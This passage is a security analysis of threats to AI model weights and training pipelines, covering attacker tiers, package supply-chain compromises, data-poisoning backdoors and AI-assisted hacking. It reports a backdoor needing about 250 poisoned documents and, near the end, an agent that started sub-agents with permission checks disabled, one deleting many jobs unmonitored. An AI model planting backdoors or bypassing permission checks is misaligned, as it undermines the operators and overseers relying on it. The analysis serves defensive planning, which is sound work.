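Dedicated machines are the cheapest way to prevent leaks between customers, and they don't depend on perfect isolation software. They don't protect against a dishonest cloud administrator. Confidential computing addresses that threat, but a planner who adopts it should spend more on physical security, because physical tampering is now one of the easier ways around it. An isolated network makes it much harder for a remote attacker to gain the control over software that TEE.fail and DDRop require.

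The next table shows the estimated lowest attacker tier that could exploit each failure. The estimates are based on the published experiments and RAND's definitions, and a particular developer's defences could change them.

| Failure | Lowest tier | Most useful defence |
|---|---|---|
| Leftover data in memory or on disk | OC1, with an ordinary customer account | Erasing storage between customers |
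| Flaw in isolation software | OC2 if the flaw is public and unfixed, otherwise OC3 | Dedicated machines, fast updates |
| Memory faults on a shared workstation card | OC3 | Server-class accelerators, no outside code |
| Abuse of a cloud administrator's access | OC3, as an insider | Confidential computing, with keys the cloud can't release |
| Tampering with a server's memory by hand | OC3, as an insider who also controls the software | Guards, locked enclosures, separate teams for hardware and software |
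| Side channel that reveals a key | OC4 | Confidential mode, strong protection for the encrypted file |
| Flaws planted in chips before delivery | OC4 or OC5 | Inspection, hardware from several suppliers |

Recent evidence differs most from RAND's scores on physical tampering. In 2024 the experts gave OC3 at most a 20% chance of penetrating hardware security. The equipment for DDRop now costs less than an OC1 attacker's budget, and published research reduces the skill required. The main remaining obstacle is getting access to both the machine and its software. In a well-run data centre, different people hold those two kinds of access, so a theft would require two dishonest employees or one with outside help. If a single technician has both, an OC3 insider could defeat a protection that the developer bought to stop state attackers.

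## Securing the training pipeline against theft and tampering

Confidential computing lets a developer confirm that a server is running an approved program, but not that the program is safe. Outsiders wrote much of that program and most of the model's training text. An attacker who tampers with either early enough doesn't need to break into the enclave where the program runs.

A training pipeline is the series of steps that turns raw data into a released model. The developer collects and filters data, assembles training code (mostly from free software packages) and runs it on a cluster of servers, which saves checkpoints. Staff and outside testers then evaluate the model, and a release system copies it to the servers that customers use. At every stage, an attacker might try to steal the weights or change how the model behaves.

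| Stage | What could help a thief | What could change the model |
|---|---|---|
| Data | A break-in at a data supplier, or a data file that runs code when someone opens it | Documents that teach unwanted behaviour |
| Software packages | Code that steals passwords and keys | Code that alters the training process |
| Training cluster | Control of servers that hold the weights | Changed settings or weights during the run |
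| Checkpoints | A forgotten copy | An altered snapshot from which training resumes |
| Evaluation | Testers or testing software with access to the weights | Altered results that hide a fault |
| Release | Keys stored in the release system | A different file from the one that staff tested |

RAND scored deliberate compromise of the machine-learning supply chain at 4 for OC3 and 5 for OC4, but the harms in the right-hand column were outside its scope. RAND also suggested that this kind of compromise may take less hacking skill and more knowledge of machine learning than other supply chain attacks. In most cases since then, the attackers have needed little of that knowledge because they were after ordinary passwords and keys.

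### Malicious packages

Developers write most AI software in Python and download packages from a public index called PyPI. A package can require others, known as dependencies, which the installer fetches automatically. A developer who chooses a few dozen packages may therefore run code from hundreds of people they have never heard of.

In December 2022, someone uploaded a malicious package to PyPI under the same name as a dependency of PyTorch, one of the main tools for training models, and the installer chose it over the genuine one (AVID, 2023). For five days, the package collected system information and files from Linux machines that installed PyTorch's "nightly" test version. Users of the stable version were unaffected, according to SecurityWeek. The package's creator denied malicious intent and claimed to have deleted the data (Wiz, 2022). The creator did not need to break into PyTorch's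 own systems, so an OC2 attacker, and perhaps an OC1 attacker, could have done the same.

The most serious recent cases involve LiteLLM, a package that lets programs send requests to many companies' AI models. Attackers published two malicious versions in March 2026, when LiteLLM had over 95 million downloads a month (*Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain*, 2026). LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) reports that the versions searched for passwords, cloud keys and other credentials, and that PyPI blocked them after about 40 minutes. People noticed the attack because a bug in the malware crashed their machines, according to Trend Micro (2026). Without the bug, the attack might have lasted much longer.

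Forty minutes was long enough for the LiteLLM attack to do lasting damage, because a stolen key works until its owner replaces it. *LiteLLM Supply-Chain Attack Exposed Credentials Across 2,500 Organizations* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reported in August that the attack might have exposed credentials from more than 2,500 organisations. The same month, TechRadar's *Massive supply-chain attack sees terabytes of data* reported that terabytes of victims' data had appeared online. That is comparable in size to a leading model's weights, although the data came from many organisations.

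Attackers compromised LiteLLM again on October 21. People downloaded the malicious version about 49,000 times, according to *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026). Within about four and a half hours of uploading it, the attacker was testing stolen Amazon credentials to see which AI models they gave access to. Wiz said this matched a known pattern in which criminals run AI services at their victims' expense. If so, the thieves wanted free use of models, not the weights. But if a developer is careless, the same credentials might also give access to its stored weights.

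Attackers can also use secrets stolen in one compromise to carry out the next. LiteLLM believes the March attackers got in through Trivy, a security scanner it used when building its software. Trend Micro attributes the attack to TeamPCP, a criminal group that had already compromised Trivy and another security tool. In November 2026, attackers hijacked Microsoft's official Agent Framework package (Fadilpašić, 2026). The malware looked for secrets for Microsoft's cloud and for two systems used to build and release software, according to Aikido's *Two malicious agent-framework releases hit PyPI in 33 minutes*. Anyone who holds such secrets may be able to tamper with other packages.

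### Exposed training clusters

Ray is a free tool that spreads AI work across many servers. In March 2024 the security company Oligo reported that attackers had taken over thousands of Ray servers open to the internet. They had controlled some of the servers for at least seven months, according to The Record. The attackers used the victims' computing power, and the breaches exposed credentials that gave access to whole databases. Oligo called the campaign the first known case of attackers exploiting AI workloads through flaws in modern AI infrastructure.

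Ray's developer, Anyscale, denied that there was a vulnerability, according to Techzine's *Large-scale attack on Ray framework exposes AI security risks*. It argued that Ray's instructions restrict it to strictly controlled networks, according to Tenable's *CVE-2023-48022*. That division of responsibility is reasonable, but it means a company can install every update and still be exposed. Many companies evidently didn't follow the instructions. When Oligo detected a second campaign in November 2025, more than 230,000 Ray servers were exposed to attackers, though not necessarily compromised, according to *ShadowRay 2.0 Exploits Ray Vulnerability to Hijack AI Clusters* (Underhill, 2025).

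A leading developer is unlikely to leave its main cluster open to the internet, but the cases still matter because Ray ran jobs without checking who had sent them. Malware that entered a private network through a bad package could therefore have run jobs on the cluster that holds the weights without getting past any further barrier. Wiz found the same kind of misplaced trust inside SAP's AI service.

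### How little poisoned data is enough

Attackers who poison training data often want to create a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. Earlier researchers assumed that the attacker controlled a certain percentage of the training data. If so, larger models are safer, because they are trained on more data and the attacker must poison more documents to reach the same percentage.

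*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando et al., 2025) reports experiments on models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, trained on 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. At every size, about 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor that made the model produce gibberish when it met the trigger, even though the largest training set was more than 40 times as big as the smallest. In fine-tuning, too, the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share of the data.

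If each of the 250 documents had 1,000 tokens, together they would make up about one millionth of the largest training set. A reviewer who read 10,000 documents at random would have about a 1% chance of finding any of the 250.

The result is only limited evidence of a danger to frontier models. Gibberish is easy to measure and fairly harmless, and the pretraining experiments don't show that 250 documents could make a model write subtly unsafe software. The largest model tested had 13 billion parameters, while Musk's figure for Grok 4 is about 230 times that. Frontier developers also train their models further after pretraining, which might weaken a backdoor. The experiments began with the poisoned documents already in the training set, so they didn't measure how hard it would be to get such documents past a developer's filters.

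Souly and colleagues call for more research on defences. Filters still help when the attacker needs a fixed number of documents. If a filter catches 90% of poisoned documents, the attacker has to supply about 2,500 to get 250 through, and a large batch of similar documents is easier to spot. Developers can also limit how much text they take from any one source. Fine-tuning data is easier to check, since 250 bad examples in a set of 10,000 make up one in 40.

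An OC1 attacker can publish 250 web pages. It may be far harder to get those pages into a frontier model's training data and produce an effect that survives until release and is useful to the attacker, but nobody has published evidence showing which tier the whole attack requires.

### Why tampering needs its own tier

RAND's 2026 report on algorithmic insights added one form of data poisoning to the scheme, but only as a way to leak secrets. MITRE's ATLAS and NIST's taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, two catalogues that RAND consulted in 2024, cover poisoning as a threat in itself. A planner can use them to list the possible ways of tampering, but they don't estimate how likely each attacker tier is to succeed.

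For people who rely on a model, tampering can be worse than theft. Suppose a bank uses a model to check its software for security flaws. If someone steals the weights, the bank's checks still work, although the thief can study the model for weaknesses. If someone has trained the model to overlook one kind of flaw, the bank and every other customer will approve unsafe software. Theft is still the greater danger if the main concern is misuse of the model's abilities.

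Tampering can also be expensive to undo. If poisoned documents entered the data at the start of training, every later checkpoint may contain their effect, and the developer may have to retrain the model. Tampering that altered the weights only at release is easier to undo, because the developer can restore the original file.

The decisive tier is defined for theft, so it doesn't cover tampering. A planner should separately record the lowest tier of attacker able to tamper, because an attacker who can't copy the weights may still be able to influence the training data.

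### The defender's controls and how they fail

**Inventory.** A developer can't check a package it doesn't know it uses, so it should first list every package, dependency, data source and tool in the pipeline, including security tools such as Trivy. Inventories often miss indirect dependencies. LiteLLM warned that people might have installed the malicious versions released in March indirectly, because other AI tools required the package. Developers usually discover a gap when a public warning about a package comes out and nobody at the company knows whether they use it.

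A developer can also use the list to fix, or "pin", the exact version of each package. Users of LiteLLM's official container image escaped the March attack because the image used pinned versions. A developer can also wait before accepting new versions. A week's delay would have avoided the malicious PyTorch package and all three malicious LiteLLM versions, because the projects' maintainers or PyPI had removed them by then. But waiting also delays urgent security fixes unless someone makes an exception, and it works only if somebody else finds the problem in the meantime.

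A digital signature lets users check that a package came from its maker and hasn't been changed since. LiteLLM began signing its container images after an attack in March. In October, its own release system built, signed and published a malicious version, so the signature was genuine. LiteLLM (2026) has since switched to a signing method that doesn't need a stored key. This prevents theft of the key, but it can't stop an attacker who controls the signing system. Checking signatures won't reveal such an attack, so someone has to examine what the package contains or does.

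**Isolated build systems.** If the machines that build software are separate from everything else, a break-in elsewhere should not reach them. After March, LiteLLM rebuilt its release system from scratch with isolated environments and short-lived credentials, according to LiteLLM's *v1.83.0*. Wang (2026), in *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release*, explains how the October attacker got around it:

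- On May 27, LiteLLM accidentally published the master key to an experimental tool. Staff noticed and removed it, but nobody cancelled the key.
- On October 10, the attacker used the key to enter the tool, which held a credential with full control over the company's code.
- The attacker tried to redirect the release system to malicious code but could not get the change approved, and then used the owner's credential to override the restriction.
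- Releases normally needed approval from an account tied to a device in LiteLLM's office. That week the company had temporarily let any two engineers approve them, and the attacker had two engineers' credentials.

Two-person approval failed here in the way RAND had warned about, because one intruder acted as both people. The device in the office would have been a stronger check, although Wang points out that the attacker could have removed that requirement too. LiteLLM noticed the malicious release after about 80 minutes and had removed every copy within three hours. By then the attacker had controlled its code for 11 days. Overrides of the release restrictions should be rare, so sending an alarm for each one to someone outside the affected accounts might have exposed the attack before publication.

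The developer keeps a provenance record for each document, which includes where it came from, when it arrived and a fingerprint, a short code that changes if the document does. Staff can use these records to detect changes made after collection, but not to detect data that was already poisoned when it was collected, such as a poisoned page from a real website. The records are most useful when a model behaves strangely and staff trace the cause to one document, because they can then find everything else from the same source.

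Suppliers of training data need the same scrutiny as suppliers of software. Mercor, which supplies AI companies with training data made by human experts, lost Meta's business after a breach, according to *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune* (Dina, 2026). A developer can't tell from its own records whether someone changed the data while the supplier still had it.

**Comparison with a known-good copy.** LiteLLM's staff compared 20 earlier PyPI releases with the source code they should have been built from, and all of them matched. The same check would have exposed the malicious March versions, which the attackers uploaded directly to PyPI. It would have been less conclusive in October, when the official release system built the package from malicious source code. An investigator would have had to compare that package with the genuine source rather than the source the release system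 used.

Model weights are harder to check in this way. A developer can fingerprint the finished file and confirm that every server is running the same file, which catches a swap at release. But nobody can calculate from the training data what the weights should be, and a second training run on a large cluster is unlikely to produce identical weights. If the tampering happened during training, the first official copy is already compromised, so every later comparison against it will succeed.

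The developer then has to rely on the model's behaviour. Ordinary tests may miss a backdoor because testers don't know the trigger. Comparing the model with an earlier version, or with one trained on different data, can reveal suspicious differences, but a new model is supposed to behave differently. Testers should also use software from outside the training pipeline, so that one compromised package can't both alter the model and hide the change.

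### One operation against many developers

RAND scored each operation against a single company. But an attacker who compromises a popular software package reaches thousands of companies at once, so one modest operation can have the effect of many attempts.

Suppose ten developers have models worth stealing, and a malicious package has a 5% chance of capturing a useful key from each. The attack would score 1 on RAND's scale against any one of them. If the outcomes are independent, the chance of capturing at least one key is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%, which is on the border between a 2 and a 3. The true figure would probably be lower, because once anyone discovers the malware, all ten developers can respond. The combined figure is also relevant only to an attacker who would accept any of the ten models, since a state that wants a particular one still has a 5% chance.

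Attackers with very different capabilities have used package compromise. Australian police have charged two men alleged to belong to TeamPCP. Amazon has linked a surge in attacks on open-source packages to a North Korean group, according to *Amazon warns AI is giving North Korean hackers a dangerous advantage* (Udinmwen, 2026). These cases support the experts who told RAND in 2025 that package compromise was feasible for attackers at every tier.

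However, an attacker who steals a key must still reach the weights and copy them out. If a developer keeps its weights on separate servers, issues short-lived keys and caps outbound data, an OC2 attacker with a stolen password would still have most of the work to do. But where a key on an engineer's ordinary computer can open the weight storage and nothing limits the download, OC2 may be the attacker tier that matters most for that developer.

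## Adjusting the tiers for attackers who use AI

An attacker who steals an engineer's password still has to reach the weights. In 2024 that took skilled people, and RAND's tiers reflect how many of them an attacker could afford and for how long. AI models can now do much of the same work, but the target hasn't changed, since the weight file is as large as before and the same employees can read it. A planner should therefore treat AI assistance as a correction to the tiers, separate from the five attack surfaces.

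Nevo and colleagues sorted operations by both resources and capabilities, and described the tiers as thresholds along a continuum. In 2024, an attacker's resources were a good guide to its capabilities. One person with a strong model may now have OC1 resources but, for some tasks, OC3 capabilities.

### What attackers have done with AI

In November 2025 Anthropic announced that it had disrupted a campaign in which a Chinese state-sponsored group used Claude to attack about 30 targets, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. People built the framework around the model and supervised the work. According to Just Security's *The Era of AI-Orchestrated Hacking Has Begun*, Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work by itself, at a peak rate of several operations per second.

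Only "a handful" of the intrusions succeeded. If that means five out of 30, the success rate was about 17%, which would fall under RAND's lowest score. Outside researchers pointed out that Claude had made up some of the data and credentials it claimed to have taken. The group relied on freely available hacking tools, so it gained speed more than new abilities. That speed could still let a leading power run more operations a year.

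By September 2026, Anthropic had seen attackers in every class it investigated work this way. The cases below come from Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) and CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds*. The last column gives a rough estimate of each attacker's tier without AI, based on its people and money.

| Attacker | What it did with Claude's help | Tier by resources |
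|---|---|---|
| Espionage group with apparent links to the Russian state | Targeted more than 20 organisations, with agents that rebuilt its malware whenever security products detected it | OC4 |
| Suspected affiliates of the ShinyHunters crime collective | Took over 2,100 sets of access tokens from more than 40 companies in about 34 hours | OC2 or OC3 |
| Two Chinese undergraduates | Found more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month | OC1 or OC2 |
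| Lone hacktivist | Attacked European political parties using stolen API keys | OC1 |

Anthropic concluded that AI had "collapsed the labor and tooling gap" between well-resourced state operations and individuals. CyberScoop went further, writing that AI had removed the skill advantage state-sponsored hackers once had over lone criminals.

The undergraduates fit the old rankings worst because they may have discovered new flaws, and the Defense Science Board put attackers who do that in its third and fourth tiers, well above amateurs. But Anthropic called the students' findings only "possible" zero-days, and a suspected flaw is not yet a working attack. In another case, criminals took more than a terabyte of data from one technology provider, so a crime syndicate can evidently move a file as large as a leading model's weights if nothing limits outgoing data.

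Anthropic chose these cases because they were notable and acknowledges that they are not typical. Between March 2025 and March 2026 it banned 832 accounts for breaking its rules on cyber misuse, most of them presumably for less dramatic activity. Anthropic also sees only the misuse of its own models. Independent confirmation is scarce, since the *International AI Safety Report* by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) also cites AI companies' analyses as evidence that state-associated groups use these tools. The cases may understate the danger in one respect, because none of the hackers used Anthropic's strongest models.

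The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has given a more modest account. On November 24 it reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). It added that none of the weaknesses involved were new and that the tools gave attackers nothing a typical attacker didn't already have. On this evidence, attackers mainly use AI to reach poorly defended targets faster and more cheaply.

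### The UK test on a hardened network

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on cyber ranges, which are simulated company networks. In April 2026, AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete one of the institute's earlier, weakly defended ranges, succeeding in three of ten attempts. AISI then built a harder range called Zero Energy, with stronger defences and no planted way in. It published the results in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026).

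The range imitates a company that does sensitive commercial research. The security firm SpecterOps helped build it, and the NCSC helped review its design. The models received a single objective, to gain administrator control of the research part of the network, and no further guidance (Zorz, 2026, *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*).

| OpenAI model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
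|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that AISI had spent five months on the range and expected it to last much longer. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all twelve runs, so its true success rate on this network is very probably above 78%.

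Several conditions favoured the models. AISI had switched off their cyber safeguards. The network ran automated protection software, but no person or AI responded to its alarms. One important Windows protection was off for technical reasons. A misconfigured router also gave the models more initial access than AISI had intended, although they had no login credentials.

AISI said the results supported OpenAI's "Critical" rating for both Astra models. OpenAI defines a Critical model as one that can find and exploit serious unknown flaws in many hardened systems without human help, or carry out a novel attack on hardened targets given only a general goal. RAND's experts would have expected such work from a state.

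*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside evaluation by Irregular, suggests that the model still has limits. In a test on real software and hardware, it succeeded on 63% of the easy challenges and 39% of the hard ones, up from 14% and 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but it solved none in the top category, "Elite".

### What $168 does and does not buy

RAND assumes an OC1 attacker has $1,000 and several days. At the median cost and time, that would cover five runs of GPT-6.2 Astra, which would take just over three days one after another. The price of skilled labour therefore no longer keeps an amateur from attempting to break into a network like this one, and the need for a team of professionals is no longer a reason to give OC1 a low score for such an attack.

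The figure doesn't show that an amateur could steal a model's weights for $168, because ordinary customers get these models with their safeguards on. OpenAI reports that Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in its tests of attempts to get around the cyber safeguards, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. These rates apply to single requests, and a whole attack takes many. An attacker can repeat a refused request, but each repetition gives OpenAI another chance to notice.

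A real developer also has a security team. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reports that the NCSC thinks such attacks would probably be detectable, and that it warned against treating the test as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation. The test's small network had no cloud services, real users or old systems, so it is weak evidence about a company with thousands of machines. A larger network could favour either side, because it is harder to search but contains more mistakes. AISI calls its findings "a floor, not a ceiling", because a larger budget or a human guide might improve the results.

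The test also ended once administrator control was reached. A thief would still have to move the weights out, and a cap on outbound data slows that step no matter how quickly the attacker got in.

The $1,000 limit on what an amateur can spend is also not firm, because an attacker can use AI that somebody else pays for. In one of Anthropic's cases, an attacker ran further attacks for about three weeks on an API key stolen from a victim.

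Safeguards on a company's AI service do not protect a developer from people who can run an open-weight model on their own machines. According to KBY Technologies, AISI's work suggests that open models are four to six months behind the leading ones, and the NCSC expects them to reach comparable hacking ability during 2027. GPT-6.2 Astra came out in mid-November 2026, so if that lag holds, open models would match it between mid-March and mid-May 2027. AISI has cautioned that an earlier measurement of this gap did not show whether open models would match the most recent jumps in ability. Even so, a planner whose defences must last through 2027 should assume that OC1 will have a model of this kind without safeguards.

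### Whether defenders gain as much

Defenders are already using the same models on a large scale to find flaws and fix them before anyone exploits them. Richard Horne, the head of the NCSC, said that the Linux kernel project alone patched more than a thousand vulnerabilities in one month (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). Officials had not yet seen a corresponding rise in exploitation.

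Finding a flaw helps a defender only once someone has fixed it and every affected organisation has installed the fix. A published fix can also show attackers where the flaw was, and Anthropic has seen criminals race to exploit such flaws before everyone updates. The NCSC now wants organisations to patch internet-facing systems within hours instead of days.

*AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that Dave Chismon, one of the NCSC's chief technology officers, expects attackers to benefit more because defenders can't yet use AI as freely. An attacker whose agent makes a mistake can usually try again, but patients may suffer if a hospital's agent wrongly shuts down a server. Safeguards can also hinder legitimate work. *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (Axios, 2026) reports that many defenders had been getting frequent refusals,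 so OpenAI offered vetted defenders a more permissive version of GPT-5.6 Sol.

Evidence from autumn 2026 suggests that attackers have the advantage over an average organisation, at least in the short term. A leading AI developer is in a better position because it can use its strongest model before anyone outside has it. OpenAI, for example, had Astra by early August, when it delayed the release because of the model's hacking abilities. It could use the delay to find and fix flaws in its own systems without waiting for customers to act. Nobody has published a measurement of how much this early access helps, and it doesn't help much with firmware that only the chip's manufacturer can repair.

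Mass patching may also reduce the strongest attackers' lead, because a state's stockpile of zero-days loses value whenever a software maker independently finds and fixes one of them. AI could therefore erode some of the states' existing advantages even as it makes amateurs more dangerous.

### What AI does not replace

AI replaces some of the things an attacker needs far better than others.

| What the attacker needs | How far AI can replace it |
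|---|---|
| Skilled hackers' time | Largely, at least against ordinary targets |
| Knowledge of unpublished flaws | Partly, because a model can search for new ones |
| Time to move a large file through a capped line | Not at all |
| An employee willing to help | Hardly, since AI can help to find and approach people but one of them must still agree |
| Entry to a building | Hardly, since someone has to go in |
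| Legal power over a supplier or cloud company | Not at all |

A state can order a company under its jurisdiction to cooperate. A criminal with the same AI model can forge such an order, but the company has no duty to obey it and can check whether it is genuine. The NCSC expects AI to leave attackers' goals broadly unchanged (*The impact of AI on cyber threat*, 2026). If political reasons now keep a state from raiding a foreign data centre, they will probably continue to do so.

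Many attacks that work through people never depended on hacking skill. The participants in the study by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues rated human intelligence and other non-cyber threats to algorithmic insights as highly feasible at every tier. A developer that responds to AI by spending only on software defences remains exposed to these attacks.

RAND's list of 38 attack vectors gives a rough idea of how far AI could shift the tiers. AI should help most with the fifteen vectors that involve unauthorised code, credentials, access control or bypassing the main security system. Eight of those were already feasible for OC1 in 2024 (they scored above 1), so AI can lower the minimum tier for at most seven. Another twelve vectors involve physical access or human intelligence. Eleven of these were feasible only for OC3 or higher, including six of the nine vectors on the whole list that were infeasible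 for everyone below OC4. AI should therefore narrow the gap between amateurs and crime syndicates more than the gap between syndicates and states.

### Rescoring one vector at a time

Moving every attacker who uses AI up a tier or two would be the simplest correction, but it would overstate their capabilities. For example, moving an amateur from OC1 to OC3 would raise the amateur's score for bribing or extorting an employee from 1 to 4, even though a language model doesn't provide the money or contacts.

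It is more accurate to keep the tiers and ask, for each attack vector, what kept the lower tiers out. Exploiting existing flaws in the machine-learning stack scored 1 for OC1 and 4 for OC3, mostly because of a difference in skill. AI could supply that skill, so a cautious planner could give OC1 a 4 as well. Getting a planted candidate hired scored 1 for both tiers, and AI gives little reason to change that. Under RAND's rule for assigning security measures to levels, each raised score may move a measure from SL3 to SL2 or SL1. The tiers also do not cover a model that is itself the unauthorised actor.

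AI also makes repeated attempts cheaper. OC2's $10,000 budget would pay for 59 runs at $168 each. If each run had a 2% chance of success and the runs were independent, the chance of at least one success would be 1 − 0.98^59, or about 70%. In practice, repeated runs of the same model tend to fail for the same reasons, as GPT-5.6 Sol's did on Zero Energy, and 59 attempts on one company would be hard to miss. But planners can no longer assume that an attacker with a small budget will try only once or twice.

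Any revised score needs a date and a note of which models it assumes. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports a February 2026 estimate from AISI that the cyber tasks leading models could complete with 80% reliability had doubled in length every 4.7 months since late 2024. Three months earlier, AISI had estimated a doubling time of 8 months. At the faster rate, the tasks become almost six times as long in a year. The NCSC considers a cyber risk analysis from 2025 or earlier probably out of date, and RAND's scores for model weights are older than that.

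## Judging a developer's claim to be secure against a tier

A developer that calls its weights secure against cybercriminals is describing its own defences on a particular date. An assessor can check the description by asking five questions in order:

1. Which attacker tier does the developer name?
2. Which attack surfaces does the claim cover?
3. What access does the attacker start with?
4. Who assessed the defences, and what could they see?
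5. Did anyone try to steal the weights as a test?

The order matters because a mistake at one step can undermine the later ones. For example, skilled testers may fail to break into a server, but that result is falsely reassuring if a contractor's account offers an easier way in.

### The named tier

Anthropic has been the most specific of the leading developers about attackers. Its *Risk Report* (2026) has an appendix on weight security, which the security blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) summarises. The company designed its ASL-3 protections to stop cybercriminal groups, hacktivists and corporate spies. It excludes sophisticated insiders and state attackers who use novel zero-day chains (several unknown flaws exploited in sequence). Faisal adds that Anthropic called its security not good enough for models at least as capable as Claude Opus 4. Anthropic also said that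 no frontier developer, including itself, could yet stop the excluded attackers.

Anthropic's ASL-3 and RAND's SL3 have similar names but cover different attackers.

| Attacker | RAND's SL3 | Anthropic's ASL-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Crime syndicate | Covered | Covered |
| Employee with no access to systems that process the weights | Covered | Covered |
| Researcher who can already read the weights | Covered | Excluded if "sophisticated" |
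| State group using known flaws or stolen passwords | Covered if the operation stays within OC3's limits | Unclear |
| State group using novel zero-day chains | Not covered | Excluded |

A developer can therefore fully meet ASL-3 and still fall short of SL3. The unclear entry matters too, because strong attackers often prefer crude methods. Anthropic's exclusion, as the blog post summarises it, applies to states that use novel chains of flaws, so a reader can't tell whether the company claims to stop a state group that logs in with a stolen password.

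A developer can exclude more attackers from a security standard without changing the standard's name. Until May 14, 2025, Anthropic explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" from ASL-3. It then amended a footnote to exclude all sophisticated insiders and all insiders working for a state, and called this a "minor revision". That month it applied the standard to Claude Opus 4. The revision matters for a threat model because it excluded the senior researcher who acts alone, which is RAND's example of an OC3 insider. An assessor should record the version and date of any policy behind a claim.

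Readers can also mistake a developer's targets for achievements. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that version 3 of Anthropic's policy names SL4 in its recommendations for the whole industry and calls for protection against insiders up to and including the chief executive. The August report shows that Anthropic had not reached that standard itself.

*Closing the AI Security Gap* quotes OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which requires additional safeguards for models with "Critical" abilities while they are still in development, "regardless of whether or when they are externally deployed". This rule now applies to OpenAI's Astra models, which the company has rated Critical in cybersecurity. The quoted rule is based on a model's abilities and doesn't specify which attackers the safeguards should stop. The article also describes the details of the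 extra security as vague or missing, so an assessor would have to ask OpenAI whether it means to stop a crime syndicate or a state.

Google DeepMind's February 2025 Frontier Safety Framework used RAND's scale directly. It recommended security at about SL2 for models that could give serious help with cyberattacks or weapons, SL3 for models that could greatly accelerate AI research, and SL4 for models that could automate it. These recommendations make the intended tiers clear, but they are not evidence that Google has reached them.

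### The surfaces behind the claim

Anthropic's claim about corporate espionage covers theft of the weights but not distillation by a rival company, which Anthropic assesses separately. According to the same blog post, the August report counts a distillation attack as successful if the distiller collects about 10,000 transcripts or more and its own model improves at high-risk tasks. Anthropic tested defences that summarise the model's reasoning and rewrite some of its working notes. These clearly reduced the improvement in coding and hacking but had mixed results in biology. They applied only to Claude Fable 5, and Anthropic called them "not yet highly robust" against deliberate attempts to get around them.

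So Anthropic could expect to stop a company at the server but might not stop the same company at the customer interface. A reader who sees "corporate espionage" on the list of covered attackers could easily miss this. An assessor should mark each of the five surfaces as covered or excluded for each tier, and treat a blank as an exclusion.

Even a careful developer can overlook a surface. In August, Anthropic admitted that its February report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Contractors use these platforms to rate the model's answers. From May 2025 to April 2026, about 50,000 of them used models without the filters that block dangerous biology, and the setting that turned the filters off also stopped the system from recording what they would have flagged.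 Anthropic later reviewed the surviving transcripts and found no evidence of worrying misuse, but it still raised its rating of the February risk from very low to low.

In a separate incident, a few contractors exploited a flaw to get an API key for models outside their assigned work, including Claude Mythos Preview, which they could reach for about two weeks. Anthropic ended the access within 90 minutes of learning about it and said that nobody had accessed any weights. Both incidents show how a rating can be wrong because of a system that the assessors never examined, however well they examined the rest, though neither is evidence that the weight file was weakly protected.

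Models that a company uses only internally need the same attention, because a claim that covers only released models could leave out the one a thief would want most. *Closing the AI Security Gap* lists several kinds of internal model that may be more dangerous than the public version, including models without safeguards, models deliberately trained to misbehave, and models with access to the company's training systems. According to Mowshowitz in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic's August report covers an internal-only model, Model 2, that is "somewhat more capable than Mythos 5".

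Restricting who may use a model doesn't necessarily protect its weights either. Mythos 5 is available by invitation, while Fable 5 is on general release with stronger filters, but the two have identical weights. Someone who stole the weights from a server running Fable would also have Mythos. The assessor therefore has to apply the stricter of the two products' security requirements to every machine that holds the weights.

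The list of surfaces also needs a date. The August report covers events up to July 15, 2026, so by early December its information was almost five months old. Anthropic expects its exposure to grow as it adds computing capacity from providers whose security is at different stages of development. It also expects weight theft to become more attractive as stricter customer checks and better defences against distillation make legitimate-looking access harder to abuse.

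### The attacker's starting point

A criminal who steals an engineer's login starts with most of that engineer's digital access, so the line between outsiders and insiders is much less clear on a network than in an employment contract. If a developer excludes insiders from its security claim because their existing access makes them hard to stop, it has to explain why an outsider with the same access would fail. Some controls do make a difference, such as a hardware key kept on the engineer's desk, which can stop a thief who has only the password but not the engineer.

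The claim also needs to cover people who work for suppliers. A technician at a rented data centre may have physical access to the machines but no permission to read the weights. A developer could reasonably class that person as an insider or as part of the supply chain, but if the insider team and the supplier team each assume that the other is responsible, nobody assesses the technician.

The same question applies to AI agents, because they often work with an employee's permissions. Anthropic's August report describes an employee who gave an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. Because of old instructions, the agent started other agents with their permission checks turned off, and one of those deleted many jobs. Automated monitoring covered none of this, so the company discovered the agents only because of the deletion. Anthropic thinks the agent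 made a mistake but has no monitoring record to confirm this. It has since added controls that would very likely have stopped the agents from skipping the permission checks.

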